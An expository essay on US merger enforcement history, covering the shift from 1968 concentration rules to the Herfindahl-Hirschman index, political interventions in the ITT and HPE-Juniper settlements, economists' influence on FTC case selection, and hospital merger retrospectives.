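The 1968 rules for mergers between competitors depended mainly on the market shares of the two firms and of the four largest firms in the market. For example, where the top four held less than about 75 percent, the Division would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with 5 percent each. The rules were stricter where concentration was rising, and the Division would ordinarily challenge a leading firm's purchase of a rival with as little as 2 percent.

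William Baxter, a law professor whom President Reagan chose to head the Division, replaced these rules. The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all firms' market shares. The index is 100², or 10,000, for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten firms with 10 percent each. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, their contribution changes from *a*² + *b*² to (*a* + *b*)², so the index rises by 2*ab*.

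Squaring gives large firms more weight, and the index also covers firms outside the top four. Baxter's rules treated a market with an index below 1,000 as unconcentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Between those levels, the Division was unlikely to challenge a merger that raised the index by less than 100 points and more likely than not to challenge one that raised it by more. Above 1,800, it was unlikely to challenge a merger that raised the index by less than 50 points and likely to challenge one that raised it by 100 or more.

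In a market of ten firms with shares of 15, 15, 15, 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3 × 225 + 4 × 100 + 3 × 25, or 1,150. If two of the 5 percent firms merge, the index rises by 2 × 5 × 5, or 50, to 1,200. The top four firms hold 55 percent before and after the merger. The Antitrust Division would ordinarily have challenged this merger under Turner but was unlikely to under Baxter.

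The example is typical. The table lists the smallest deals that the 1968 rules ordinarily opposed and how much each would raise the index.

| Combined share of the four largest firms | Buyer's share | Target's share | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% or more | 4% | 4% | 32 |
| About 75% or more | 10% | 2% | 40 |
| About 75% or more | 15% | 1% | 30 |
| Less than about 75% | 5% | 5% | 50 |
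| Less than about 75% | 10% | 4% | 80 |
| Less than about 75% | 15% | 3% | 90 |
| Less than about 75% | 20% | 2% | 80 |
| Less than about 75% | 25% | 1% | 50 |

The Department had found that a score of 1,800 on the index corresponds roughly to a 70 percent share for the top four firms, the older measure. The first three deals in the table would therefore usually have been in highly concentrated markets, where they fall below Baxter's 50-point limit. The other five fall below his 100-point limit for moderately concentrated markets. Baxter's limits thus let through nearly every deal at the edge of Turner's rules. He kept one strict rule for dominant firms. If the market leader had a share of at least 35 percent and was about twice as large as the next firm, the Division would probably stop it from buying a rival with even 1 percent of the market.

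The two sets of guidelines also defined markets differently, and a firm's market share depends on how the market is defined. Under the 1968 guidelines, the Division could treat a product as a market if businesses commonly treated it as distinct, even when most buyers could reasonably switch to something else. If several geographic markets seemed reasonable, the Division would ordinarily challenge a merger that looked illegal in any one of them.

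Baxter's guidelines use a thought experiment instead. Suppose one company sold all the cola in the country and raised the price by 5 percent. If so many people switched to other soft drinks within a year that the increase was unprofitable, then cola is too narrow a market. The analyst adds the closest substitutes and repeats the test until a price rise would be profitable. This is a question for economists, who need evidence about how buyers respond to prices to answer it. The test also limits the lawyers' freedom to choose a market in which the merging firms look large.

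Baxter made smaller changes to how the Division treated cost savings from mergers. In 1968 it had refused to accept them as a justification except in exceptional circumstances, partly because it found claims about them hard to verify. The 1982 guidelines allowed for them only in close cases. A 1984 revision went further and committed the Division to considering savings if firms had clear and convincing evidence.

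The new rules were much more lenient toward mergers between firms that don't compete, such as a manufacturer and its supplier. The department would oppose these deals only if they would substantially harm competition between rivals. The old rules on such deals had seldom led to cases anyway, according to a 1982 article in the Cato Institute's archive.

Merger enforcement fell sharply. The law professor E. Thomas Sullivan (1986), in *The Antitrust Division as a Regulatory Agency*, counted 24 merger cases in 1968, the Division's peak year. In Reagan's first five years it brought 26 in total, although firms notified it of more than 10,000 deals. Comparing those last two numbers makes the Division look more passive than it was, since most notified deals are harmless and the threat of a suit stopped another five deals without a case. The guidelines can't explain the whole decline, because they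 left plenty of mergers open to challenge. If two of the 10 percent firms in the example had merged, the index would have risen by 200 points, and a challenge would have been more likely than not. The rest of the decline probably came from the people applying the rules, who thought most mergers were good for the economy.

### How guidelines reach the courts

American judges don't have to follow merger guidelines. In *Antitrust Policy* (Areeda, Baxter and Reasoner, 1994), the law professor Phillip Areeda wrote that courts, not Congress or the administration, make most American antitrust policy. He also described how an agency can influence the courts.

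The merger guidelines have most of their influence outside court. Companies ask their lawyers whether the government is likely to sue over a deal, and the lawyers consult the guidelines. A company may then abandon or redesign the deal. If the government decides not to challenge a deal, it can be effectively immune from legal challenge, because private parties rarely sue over mergers.

When a case does go to court, the judge can use the guidelines as a ready-made method. Judges know less about markets than the agency's staff, and Areeda noted that they sometimes adopt its guidelines. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), Judge Casey Pitts acknowledged that the guidelines lack the force of law, but cited appeals court rulings that treat them as "persuasive authority". He then judged whether the merger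 before him looked illegal by using the current guidelines, which date from 2023, and their thresholds for the index that Baxter brought into the Division's guidelines in 1982.

But the guidelines did not replace the older law. Pitts also considered a 1963 Supreme Court precedent under which courts presume a merger illegal if the combined firm has at least 30 percent of the market. The merged firm in his case would have had about 27 percent, which made him less confident that the government would win.

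Judges' outlook also affected how readily they accepted the new economics. Reagan appointed 78 appeals court judges and 290 trial judges, about 47 percent of those on the federal bench. Areeda expected Reagan's appointees to find fewer antitrust violations, though he called the link very loose. The guidelines and the new judges arrived in the same decade and moved court rulings in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Areeda mostly approved of the change, and Baxter was one of his co-authors.

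### The ITT settlement of 1971

The head of the Antitrust Division answers to the attorney general, who answers to the President. This reporting line matters when a powerful company complains to the White House.

The best-known case began under Richard McLaren, a Chicago litigator who became head of the Division in 1969. He wanted to stop conglomerate mergers, which join firms in unrelated businesses. One of his main targets was International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), which had acquired more than 100 companies between 1961 and 1968. McLaren sued over ITT's deals with the food-service company Canteen, the fire-alarm maker Grinnell and the insurer Hartford.

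McLaren was not acting on the advice of economists. According to Baker and Niefer's *Politics, Policy, and Antitrust*, he disliked seeing distant corporations take over solid regional firms. A White House task force led by the Chicago economist George Stigler concluded in 1969 that vigorous action against conglomerates was "not defensible" on existing knowledge. Willard Mueller, the former head of the FTC's economics bureau, did support McLaren, testifying that such mergers would eventually harm competition in many markets, although he couldn't say which. The judge in the Grinnell case rejected this argument, and the Division lost both that case and the one over Canteen.

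McLaren wanted to take the Grinnell case to the Supreme Court. On 19 April 1971 President Nixon telephoned Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, and ordered him to drop it, saying that otherwise McLaren would be out within an hour. Kleindienst told the attorney general, John Mitchell, that he would resign if he had to obey, and within days Nixon withdrew the order. The government began its appeal in May but settled all three cases in August. ITT kept Hartford, the company it wanted most. In return it gave up Canteen, Grinnell's fire-protection business, the car-rental firm Avis, a housebuilder and a life insurer, and accepted limits on future acquisitions.

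McLaren had at first insisted that ITT give up Hartford. He later told the Senate that he had changed his mind partly because of a report on the financial damage this would do to ITT. The report was by Richard Ramsden, an outside financial analyst whom White House aide Peter Flanigan had found for McLaren. The Division thus relied on financial advice obtained through the White House, even though the President had tried to end the case. The Division's own Economics Section still existed mainly to support litigation. An in-house office with the standing to check Ramsden's work would have given McLaren a better basis for his decision, or at least made it easier to defend.

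In February 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson alleged that ITT had bought the settlement with a $400,000 contribution to the Republican convention. Baker and Niefer think McLaren settled on the merits. The Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court, had expected to lose all three lawsuits, and Archibald Cox, the first Watergate special prosecutor, considered the terms a good bargain. Baker and Niefer both worked at the Division, and Baker was on its senior staff at the time, so they have some interest in defending its reputation. Their argument about the terms is still convincing, but it doesn't show that McLaren would have settled without the President's intervention.

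The affair is a poor test of an economics office, since the Division didn't create one until two years later. But it does show that independence doesn't guarantee good economics. Nixon withdrew his order after an official threatened to resign. This protected a policy that leading economists considered unfounded, and the courts agreed with them.

Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act. Before a judge can approve a settlement of a government antitrust suit, the company must disclose its contacts with officials, the public must have a chance to comment, and the judge must find that the settlement serves the public interest.

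### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sold wireless networks to large organisations, and together with Cisco they controlled more than 70 percent of the American market. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop the deal.

The two sides' economists barely disagreed about concentration. The government's expert calculated that the merger would raise the index by 343 points to 3,874, and HPE's expert put the rise at 331 points, to 3,364. Even under Baxter's rules, the Division would probably have challenged a merger with either set of figures.

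HPE hired lobbyists connected to the Trump administration and began to negotiate. It offered to license some of Juniper's software and later to sell Instant On, a line of products mainly for small businesses. The Division's leaders considered this inadequate and wanted a much larger sale, including Juniper's wireless business. Chetan Sanghvi, an economics official, asked HPE why it couldn't sell the whole division that served large sites and branch offices. HPE replied that this was not feasible for technical, operational and financial reasons.

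In June 2025 HPE took its case to the Justice Department's chief of staff and the acting associate attorney general, who both ranked above the Division. By the end of the month they had settled for the software licence and Instant On. Two senior Division officials who had objected, Roger Alford and William Rinner, lost their jobs in July, and the Department accused them of insubordination. Gail Slater, the head of the Division, left in February 2026. Baker and Niefer write that the reported events go "well beyond anything that we ever saw" in nearly four decades of combined service at the Division.

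The Division had about 50 economists with doctorates at the time, and they could not prevent any of this. A separate economics office gives economists direct access to the agency's head, but that access can't help much when someone above the agency has overruled its head. In 1971 McLaren's superior, Kleindienst, threatened to resign, whereas in 2025 the superiors of the Division's leaders made the settlement themselves.

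According to Judge Pitts's order, the Division's staff may have recommended against suing. If so, their superiors overruled them twice, once to bring the case and once to settle it, and describing the dispute as experts against politicians would also be too simple.

The economic evidence did help outsiders. A group of states joined the Tunney Act proceedings and gained access to internal documents and testimony. Their expert, the economist Carl Shapiro, used the government expert's own estimates to show that Instant On had only 0.1 percent of the market. Pitts wrote that without the states, the public would never have known that the Department's leaders had overridden the Division's staff.

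Pitts nevertheless approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. He found that HPE had failed to disclose meetings with national security officials and that the Department had failed to disclose other remedies it had considered. He also accepted that blocking the merger would have been better for competition. But he could not block it himself or reject the settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it. If he rejected the settlement, the government might lose at trial or drop the case, and the merger would then go ahead without conditions.

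Lawyers disagree about how much force the Tunney Act still has. A law professor whose work Judge Pitts had cited argued in The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision* that Pitts had misunderstood his role and blessed corruption. Shubha Ghosh, in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, thought the case showed that the act was still viable. Anderson reports in *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval* that HPE regarded its disclosure failures as "procedural and non-prejudicial". Pitts's ruling leaves the states free to challenge the merger in their own lawsuit.

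## How economists changed case selection at the Federal Trade Commission, 1961 to 1984

The FTC brought its economists back into one office in 1961 but gave them no authority over cases. Lawyers still ran the investigations, and the commissioners still voted. Over the next 20 years, though, economists gained a lot of influence over which cases the agency pursued. They used it to promote some of the FTC's most ambitious cases in the early 1970s and to stop cases in the early 1980s. The main sources for this history are Pautler and the former bureau heads who spoke at the FTC's 2003 roundtable, and several of them were defending their own records.

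### How economists got a say

In 1962 the economics bureau took over the first screening of mergers, although lawyers could overrule its choices. By 1964 the FTC had a merger screening committee, and the manager of the bureau's casework always took part. The lawyers' merger division also consulted economists before it opened or closed an investigation or negotiated a settlement. At first only about 14 economists worked on antitrust cases, too few to cover them all. Mueller persuaded the chairman, Dixon, that increasingly complex cases needed better-trained staff.

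Mueller also advised the commissioners directly. He mostly stayed away from his own staff's cases so that he could still advise the commissioners after the FTC had issued a complaint. In 1963 he worked with Commissioner Philip Elman and Richard Posner on the decision against Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox. The decision cites leading economists throughout. Unlike most of the bureau's heads, Mueller also built relationships with Congress and the White House. One result was a rule of May 1969 that required companies with more than $250 million in assets to report in advance mergers worth over $10 million. In 1976 Congress extended advance reporting to most large mergers.

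Nearly all these gains were in mergers. Economists gained a role in other antitrust cases only after 1969, when outside critics attacked the FTC for spending its time on trivial matters. Staff had often picked cases from mailed complaints, many of them from firms annoyed with a rival. Caspar Weinberger, the next chairman, removed 18 of the 31 most senior staff and changed the criteria for choosing cases.

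Before these reforms, a few senior lawyers could get a non-merger case approved by talking to a deputy director of the Bureau of Competition, which houses the FTC's antitrust lawyers. By the mid-1970s the bureau had a formal evaluation committee, where economists had some influence. They could now object before the lawyers had spent years on a case. Lawyers also needed economists more because the courts were moving away from per se rules.

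### Influence without authority

Economists still could not veto anything. Pautler writes that their bureau's only power was its ability to persuade the commissioners. Lawyers therefore had a reason to listen to economists only when the commissioners did. Robert Katzmann, in a 1980 study of the FTC, found that managers in the Bureau of Competition paid little attention to economists until the commissioners became receptive to them. The managers began to include economists earlier after they had won enough arguments at commission meetings.

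One of those arguments became public in 1975. Lawyers wanted to bring a case against the American Gas Association, a trade body, for reporting smaller gas reserves to the government than its members had. The economists looked at all the data and found that some figures were too low but others were too high, with no consistent pattern. The commissioners agreed with the economists. A congressman then obtained the internal analysis, and economists had to defend it at a hearing.

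Lawyers could limit the economists' influence by controlling what they knew. In the 1980s one lawyer borrowed a pair of smart shoes from an economist for a meeting. The economist learned only later that the meeting had been a briefing for a commissioner on a case they were both working on. Chairmen could interfere too. In the 1960s Chairman Dixon monitored conversations between Elman and Mack Folsom, one of the bureau's managers.

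### The Robinson-Patman Act

The economists' clearest success was ending a class of cases brought under the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936. The Act limits when suppliers can charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods. Its supporters wanted to protect small shops from chains that could demand discounts. A supplier can defend a discount by proving that the large order cost less to fill, and the FTC's accountants spent much of their time checking such claims.

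Economists disliked the Robinson-Patman Act because it can discourage price cuts. If a food company offers a chain 5 percent off but can't prove that the chain costs 5 percent less to supply, its safest course is to withdraw the discount, and the chain's customers then pay more. The economics bureau had opposed Robinson-Patman cases since at least the mid-1960s. By the end of that decade, nobody asked for its opinion on most of them because everyone knew it would object.

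The FTC began to cut back on Robinson-Patman cases in the late 1960s and had almost given them up by the mid-1970s. Lawyers who specialised in them complained to sympathetic congressmen, and in 1975 the House Small Business Committee held hearings on the economists' attitude, which Pautler describes as an attempt to "impeach" them. F. M. Scherer, then head of the bureau, testified with evidence that the FTC's enforcement mainly hurt the small firms it was supposed to help. Enforcement continued to decline, and the agency later adopted the economists' views. In 2003 Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, told the roundtable it was "sad but true" that the bureau had once supported Robinson-Patman cases.

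Scherer's evidence addressed the concerns of the law's supporters, since it covered small firms as well as shoppers. But Congress never agreed that the law was a mistake, and by 2015 it had still not repealed the act, eight years after a federal commission recommended repeal. Every agency has to choose among possible cases, but dropping nearly all the cases under one statute comes close to repealing it. Even if the economists were right about the law, they may have helped the FTC make a decision that belonged to Congress.

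### Breakfast cereals

Economists were pressing for more enforcement elsewhere at the same time. Structuralist economics dominated the bureau, and its members thought the FTC should stop pursuing small firms and take on concentrated industries. In September 1969, shortly before he left, Mueller sent the commissioners a memorandum about breakfast cereals. Michael Mann, who ran the bureau in the early 1970s, said in a 1973 speech that the bureau had "played a strong role in the emergence and character" of the cereals case and another against Xerox.

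The FTC accused Kellogg and the other big cereal makers of sharing a monopoly, but did not allege that they had met to fix prices. According to the economists' theory, the companies kept newcomers out by launching so many brands that they left no gap in the market. If cereals are arranged on a line from plain to very sweet, with an existing brand at every point, a new brand will have close neighbours on both sides and may never sell enough to cover the cost of launching it. The existing companies can then keep prices high without any agreement. The industry's heavy advertising and years of very high profits seemed to support the theory.

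Both facts were open to dispute. Accounting profits can overstate true profitability, for example when a company treats advertising as a yearly expense even though it builds a lasting brand. The two sides argued at length over how to measure the cereal makers' profits and what a competitive cereal industry would have looked like. Even if the FTC had won, someone would have had to decide how many cereals were too many and what to do about the surplus.

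Economists inside the FTC also disagreed about the theory. At the roundtable, Muris recalled Michael Glassman, one of the case's main supporters, explaining it to John Peterman, who later ran the bureau. "It's a spatial monopoly, John," Glassman said. Muris recalled that Peterman's eyes grew wider and wider as he listened.

Politics also hurt the case. The FTC was trying to limit television advertising aimed at children, so it appeared to be attacking the cereal companies from two directions. In the 1980 election, both main presidential candidates said they opposed the cereals case. The case eventually failed, as did most of the FTC's other cases of this kind, though Scherer continued to defend the cereals case.

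The Xerox case appeared to have a better result. In a 1975 settlement, Xerox agreed to license any three of its copier patents free of charge and others for a fee. Scherer believes the licensing worked. A Xerox chief executive later wrote that the case had distracted the company from the real threat, its Japanese competitors. Both views may be right, because Japanese firms might have used the licences to build better copiers, but it isn't clear whether they did.

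One contributor to a 1981 book co-edited by Muris blamed the economists' excessive attachment to structuralism for encouraging such cases. Other critics said that the FTC was attacking monopolies without a defensible economic theory. A 1981 article in the Cato Institute's archive pointed out that these critics had not reviewed the agency's whole antitrust programme before making this charge. The charge is also slightly unfair to the cereals case, which had a fairly sophisticated theory, but the FTC could not turn it into a measurable violation with a workable remedy.

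David Scheffman, who led the bureau twice, thought economists' influence on antitrust peaked with the big cases of the 1970s. If he was right, it peaked in cases that the FTC mostly lost. Having economists help choose cases did not protect the agency from bad ones, because the economists shared a theory that was about to go out of fashion. Scherer had seen part of the danger in 1973, before he joined the bureau, when he wrote a report criticising its attempt to pick cases by feeding figures on market structure into a model.

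### The Exxon case

The FTC's case against the eight largest oil companies owed more to Congress than to economists. Members of Congress wanted action against the industry, and the FTC alleged that the companies had reduced competition through various common practices. Years later, its staff still had no convincing theory of how these practices had reduced competition.

In 1977 Darius Gaskins, then head of the economics bureau, brought in a large team of outside economists and oil experts, with the agreement of the Bureau of Competition's director. The team concluded that government regulation, not market power, had caused most of the fixable problems, and advised the FTC to drop the case. The Bureau of Competition's director suppressed the team's report, and the FTC continued the case for several more years before abandoning it.

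Gaskins had the independence and access that a separate economics office is supposed to provide, and he had recruited outsiders who could not be dismissed as disgruntled staff. None of this was enough against a case that Congress wanted and the lawyers had already spent years on. This account comes largely from Gaskins and Scherer, and the lawyers might describe the suppression differently. Pautler suggests that the case was politically useful because it gave Congress an outlet for complaints about the oil companies, and that Congress might have done something worse without it.

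Scheffman said that he and Steven Salop developed their work on "raising rivals' costs" largely while looking for a theory that would fit the Exxon case. The idea is that a firm can gain by making it more expensive for its competitors to do business.

### The Line of Business programme

Cases like these needed better data on profits. Conglomerates published only company-wide figures, so a company selling both coffee and paint could hide an unusually high profit on coffee. In the early 1960s Mueller had tried to study the 1,000 largest manufacturers, but Congress barred the FTC from spending money on the study.

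The FTC made a second attempt with the Line of Business programme, ordering about 460 large companies to divide their accounts among some 260 industry categories. This produced figures on more than 4,000 lines of business. Congress had made the programme possible in 1973 with a clause in a bill about the Alaskan oil pipeline. After a long legal fight with the companies, the FTC collected data for 1974 to 1977. It kept each company's figures secret but let approved researchers use them to study subjects such as research spending and diversification.

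The companies complained about the cost of keeping special accounts. Scherer thought they really feared that the FTC would use the figures to sue them, and they had grounds for this fear. The FTC's 1972 annual report listed choosing targets for cases among the programme's goals, and a project to use the data this way survived into the early 1980s. The lawyer Ira Millstein led the opposition on behalf of the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies. In 1980 Congress repealed the clause that had helped the programme.

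The FTC stopped collecting the data in 1981 and voted to end the programme in 1984, although its staff had defended the programme in a long cost-benefit analysis. James Miller, the chairman at the time, later said the main reason was that the programme had powerful enemies in Congress. The FTC was already in trouble there and wanted to avoid unnecessary fights.

Economists had also become less interested in this sort of data. Many no longer trusted accounting profits as a measure of monopoly, and researchers were starting to compare prices in similar markets instead. This helps explain why no later head of the bureau tried to revive the programme, but it probably wasn't the main reason the programme ended. Several academics wrote to the FTC to support the programme, and economists were still publishing research from its data in the late 1980s.

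### The turn after 1981

In 1981, President Reagan appointed Miller as the first economist to chair the FTC. Miller put other economists into management jobs, including in the consumer protection bureau, which lawyers had always run. In its 1982 annual report, the agency said that economic issues now received more attention and that lawyers were taking courses in antitrust economics.

Paul Rubin, an economist who worked on consumer protection, taught one such course to senior lawyers for a few hours a day over a week or two. He doubted that they all appreciated it, but he was sure they liked him better as a professor than as an economist who analysed the cases they wanted to bring.

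The evaluation committees dated from the 1970s, but senior officials now used economic review more strictly. According to Marc Eisner, they stopped recommendations that lacked economic merit from reaching the commissioners. This spared the commissioners from reading about weak cases, but it also removed one of the main benefits claimed for a separate economics office, because the commissioners could not judge for themselves how weak the cases were.

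The economists also wanted looser rules for mergers. In 1981 Peterman, then the bureau's deputy director, asked leading economists how concentrated a market should be before the government challenged a merger. Their answers varied widely, but typical ones fell between 2,500 and 3,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The highest threshold that the Justice Department chose in 1982 was much lower, at 1,800. Peterman argued for a high threshold that would bind the agency. Thomas Campbell of the Bureau of Competition preferred a lower one, or none, with more discretion for the staff.

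The two professions had thus reversed their positions since the 1950s, when FTC lawyers wanted simple rules and economists such as Markham wanted to weigh each case. Miller's FTC issued its own merger statement without numerical thresholds. In practice, both agencies soon stopped challenging mergers at the concentration levels in the 1982 guidelines and challenged them only in more concentrated markets.

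Economists could also affect individual decisions. In December 1983 the FTC allowed General Motors and Toyota to make cars in a joint venture. The economics bureau had contributed an analysis of more than 1,000 pages, and both supporters and critics of the decision thought the analysis made a difference.

Miller's arrival explains only part of the change. Cases against manufacturers' restrictions on their dealers fell sharply between 1975 and 1985, but the decline began before he took over. William Comanor, who led the bureau in the late 1970s, said that the bureau's studies criticizing such cases followed a trend already under way in universities. The Supreme Court's 1977 *Sylvania* decision had also made these cases harder to win.

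Pautler thinks economists as a group may have had their greatest influence in the early 1980s, whereas Scheffman chose the 1970s. Economists are best known for starting large cases in the 1970s and for preventing them in the 1980s, although they opposed Robinson-Patman cases throughout. A chairman who gives economists more power in order to increase or reduce enforcement may therefore find that their views have changed, as they did when the Chicago school gained ground.

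### "Case killers"

Lawyers at the FTC had called economists "case killers" since the 1970s, partly because the two groups had different roles. A lawyer who has built a case wants to bring it to trial, and an economist evaluating it can stop it without having to propose anything better.

Katzmann heard the complaint from lawyers in the 1970s and judged it overstated. The cereals case supports his view, because economists were among its strongest supporters. The complaint fits the early 1980s better, when some lawyers were still making it.

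Relations between lawyers and economists had not improved much by February 1992, when the trade newsletter *FTC Watch* published a poll of the agency's staff under a headline that called the two groups "poles apart". The lawyers wanted economists to "get out of the way", and the economists wanted the FTC to reverse its position on a few issues. Pautler suspects that the most disgruntled people in both bureaus were the most likely to answer. He also notes that nobody would ask economists to get out of the way if they had no influence.

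### Measuring the economists' influence

Malcolm Coate, an FTC economist, spent years trying to measure that influence in a series of studies of the agency's merger files. The first, *Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges* (Coate, Higgins and McChesney, 1990), examined merger decisions from the 1980s. The FTC was more likely to challenge a merger when its lawyers and economists agreed on the merits, when *The Wall Street Journal* had written about the deal, and when Congress had recently held more hearings.

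Coate later extended the data to 1996 in *Merger Enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission in Three Presidential Administrations*, which found that the economists' recommendations had a statistically significant effect on the FTC's decisions. Pautler summarises the series for mergers between competitors from 1982 to 2000 and reports that the economists' recommendations mattered, but less than the lawyers'. He regards this as the closest thing to systematic evidence of the bureau's influence.

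The results on politics are harder to interpret. Fred McChesney, who co-wrote the 1990 study, has argued that political pressure drives antitrust enforcement. Baer and Balto (1999), in *The Politics of Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, replied that the study's results fit the opposite explanation equally well. A merger that would clearly raise prices is likely to attract reporters and congressional hearings, unite the FTC's lawyers and economists, and end in a challenge. The hearings would then predict the challenge without causing it. Baer had run the Bureau of Competition and Balto worked there, so they were defending their own agency, but their objection is sound.

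*A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Coate 2002) used mergers from 1983 to 2000 and described a looser kind of control. The President sets the agenda within the range of policies that Congress will accept, so a new president or a new Congress can change merger policy but doesn't always. This is more plausible than the idea that hearings decide individual cases. An FTC working paper by Coate and Andrew Kleit studied a later stage, the commissioners' rulings after a full trial before the agency's own judge. Both the legal merits and institutional factors affected those rulings.

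Baer and Balto's objection also applies to the staff's recommendations. Lawyers and economists read the same documents, and a strong case will usually persuade both groups and then the commissioners. A researcher can control for market shares and other recorded facts, but not for everything the staff learned from interviews. Staff may also adjust their advice to what they expect the commissioners to accept, in which case a recommendation would closely match the decision without having influenced it.

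Only cases on which the FTC's lawyers and economists disagree can show whose advice the commissioners follow. Suppose the FTC reviews 100 mergers and the two groups agree on 80. If the commissioners side with the lawyers in 13 of the other 20, the finding that lawyers matter more is based on a difference of six cases. The disagreements that reach the commissioners are also unusual, because the staff normally settle their differences first.

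Figures on how often the FTC acts raise a similar problem. Coate (2009), in *Bush, Clinton, Bush*, found that the FTC acted against 52.5 percent of the mergers between competitors that it fully investigated in fiscal years 1989 to 1992, 68.5 percent in 1993 to 2000 and 70.4 percent in 2001 to 2008. Coate notes that the rise suggests better case selection if the agency's standards stayed the same. Stricter standards could have produced the same rise without any improvement in case selection.

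The files also leave out much of the economists' work. A deal that economists dismissed at the screening committee never received a full investigation, and a lawyer who expected their opposition might not have proposed a case. Economists may have influenced cases more at these early stages than through the final recommendations that Coate could count.

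## The Federal Trade Commission's research on hospital mergers

Coate's figures show how often the FTC acted against mergers, but not whether it chose the right ones. Finding that out requires a merger retrospective, a study of what happened to prices or quality after a completed merger. FTC staff have done far more of these than any other group of researchers, according to an FTC speech, *Retrospectives at the FTC*. The best known are about hospitals, and they followed a long run of defeats in court.

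### Why hospitals kept winning

The FTC and the Justice Department lost seven hospital merger cases in a row between 1989 and 1999, by Froeb and colleagues' count. Judges accepted the hospitals' argument that not-for-profit hospitals, which have no owners to enrich, would not use a merger to raise prices. They also accepted the argument that the merging hospitals competed with many others over a wide area, so losing one competitor would hardly matter.

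Courts drew that area using a patient-flow test that the economists Kenneth Elzinga and Thomas Hogarty had devised in the early 1970s. The analyst draws a boundary, then calculates the share of residents who use hospitals inside it and the share of those hospitals' patients who live inside it. If either share is below a threshold, typically 75 or 90 percent, the analyst widens the boundary and recalculates.

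Suppose a town has two hospitals and 1,000 residents who need hospital care. The two hospitals treat 700, and the other 300 go to a city an hour away. Because only 70 percent stay, the town fails the test, and the analyst adds the city and its ten hospitals to the market. If all 12 hospitals are the same size, a merger of the town's two raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 139 points to 972, which Baxter's rules treated as unconcentrated. With the town alone as the market, the same merger raises the index from 5,000 to 10,000, which is a monopoly.

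The 1982 guidelines set a better test, which was whether a single owner of both hospitals could profitably raise prices by 5 percent. Suppose an average stay brings in $10,000 and costs the hospital $6,000. Together, the two hospitals make $2.8 million on their 700 patients. After the increase they make $4,500 on each patient, so they gain as long as they keep at least 623. If 35 patients leave, profit rises by almost $200,000, so the town is a market on its own even though 30 percent of its residents go elsewhere.

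The patient-flow test fails because it uses the patients who travel to predict what everyone else would do. The 300 who travel may want a particular surgeon or work in the city. The 700 who stay prefer to do so, and because insurers pay most of the bill, few would notice a 5 percent price increase.

In this example the hospitals can lose up to 77 patients, or 11 percent, without being worse off. Economists call this figure the critical loss. Both the agencies and the hospitals sometimes used it to define markets, according to *The Continuing Saga of Hospital Merger Enforcement* (2019). The arithmetic is sound, but the analyst still has to estimate how many patients would leave, and could easily guess too high after looking at the 300 travellers.

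According to the FTC, the two agencies had largely stopped challenging hospital mergers by the end of the 1990s because they did not expect to win.

### Four mergers

In 2002 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, set up a task force on merger litigation and had the agency's economists study completed hospital mergers, both to find ones worth challenging and to learn how hospitals compete. The economists could follow the example of Michael Vita and Seth Sacher, who had studied a 1990 merger in Santa Cruz, California, that the FTC had let through. Vita and Sacher found that prices rose at both the buyer and its main rival, which was evidence against the argument that not-for-profit hospitals wouldn't use market power to raise prices.

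Farrell, Pautler and Vita (2009), all of them FTC economists, summarise three further studies in *Economics at the FTC*. Each study compared the change in the merged hospitals' prices with the change at similar hospitals. If prices rose by 30 percent at the merged hospitals and by 10 percent at the others, the estimated effect is roughly 20 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. As an equation, with one observation for each hospital stay, it reads:

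ln *p* = α + β*M* + γ*POST* + δ(*M* × *POST*) + λ*X* + ε

Here *p* is the price of the stay, *M* is 1 for a merging hospital and 0 for any other, and *POST* is 1 after the merger and 0 before it. *X* covers the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and type of insurance, as well as features of the hospital, and ε is everything else. β measures any lasting price difference between merging and other hospitals, and γ measures any change common to both. δ measures the effect of the merger, but only if the two groups' prices would have moved in parallel without it.

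The economists subpoenaed records from hospitals and insurers to find out what insurers had actually paid. One hospital stay can produce many separate claims, so the economists first had to add up the claims for each stay.

| Merger | Comparison group | Price data | Estimated change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston Northwestern and Highland Park, Illinois (2000) | Chicago-area hospitals, in four versions | Five insurers | Up 23–35%, 16–27%, 49–65% and 11–20% for four insurers; no significant change for the fifth |
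| St. Therese and Victory, Waukegan, Illinois (2000) | Chicago-area hospitals, in three versions | The same five insurers | Down 12–16%, 5–8% and 20–22% for three insurers; up 19–28% and 4–11% for two |
| Alta Bates and Summit, California (late 1990s) | 40 to 71 urban hospitals with at least 200 beds | Three insurers and the merged hospitals | Summit up 23%, 25% and 50%; no significant change at Alta Bates |
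| New Hanover and Cape Fear, North Carolina (1998) | 9 or 11 large urban hospitals in the state | Four insurers and New Hanover | Up 57% and 65% for two insurers; no significant change for one; down 30% for one |

Prices clearly rose after the Evanston and Summit mergers. A judge had refused to stop the Summit merger in December 1999, partly because he thought the market was much wider than California's attorney general claimed. The Waukegan merger, which showed no such increase, is just as informative. Deborah Haas-Wilson and Christopher Garmon studied it and the Evanston merger, both in Illinois, with the same method and the same insurers, so the method evidently doesn't find price increases wherever economists apply it.

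Steven Tenn, who studied the California merger, speculated about why its two hospitals differed, and his explanation is plausible. Alta Bates treated many privately insured patients and Summit treated few. In Tenn's account, insurers could therefore threaten to send Summit's patients to Alta Bates, but a threat to send Alta Bates's patients to Summit was weak.

The large differences between insurers are a reason for caution. A hospital signs a separate contract with each insurer, so thousands of stays may reflect a single negotiation, and one unusually good or bad deal can look like an effect of the merger. The comparison groups were also imperfect. Some Chicago hospitals had also merged, and others might have raised their prices because Evanston did, so Haas-Wilson and Garmon tried several groups.

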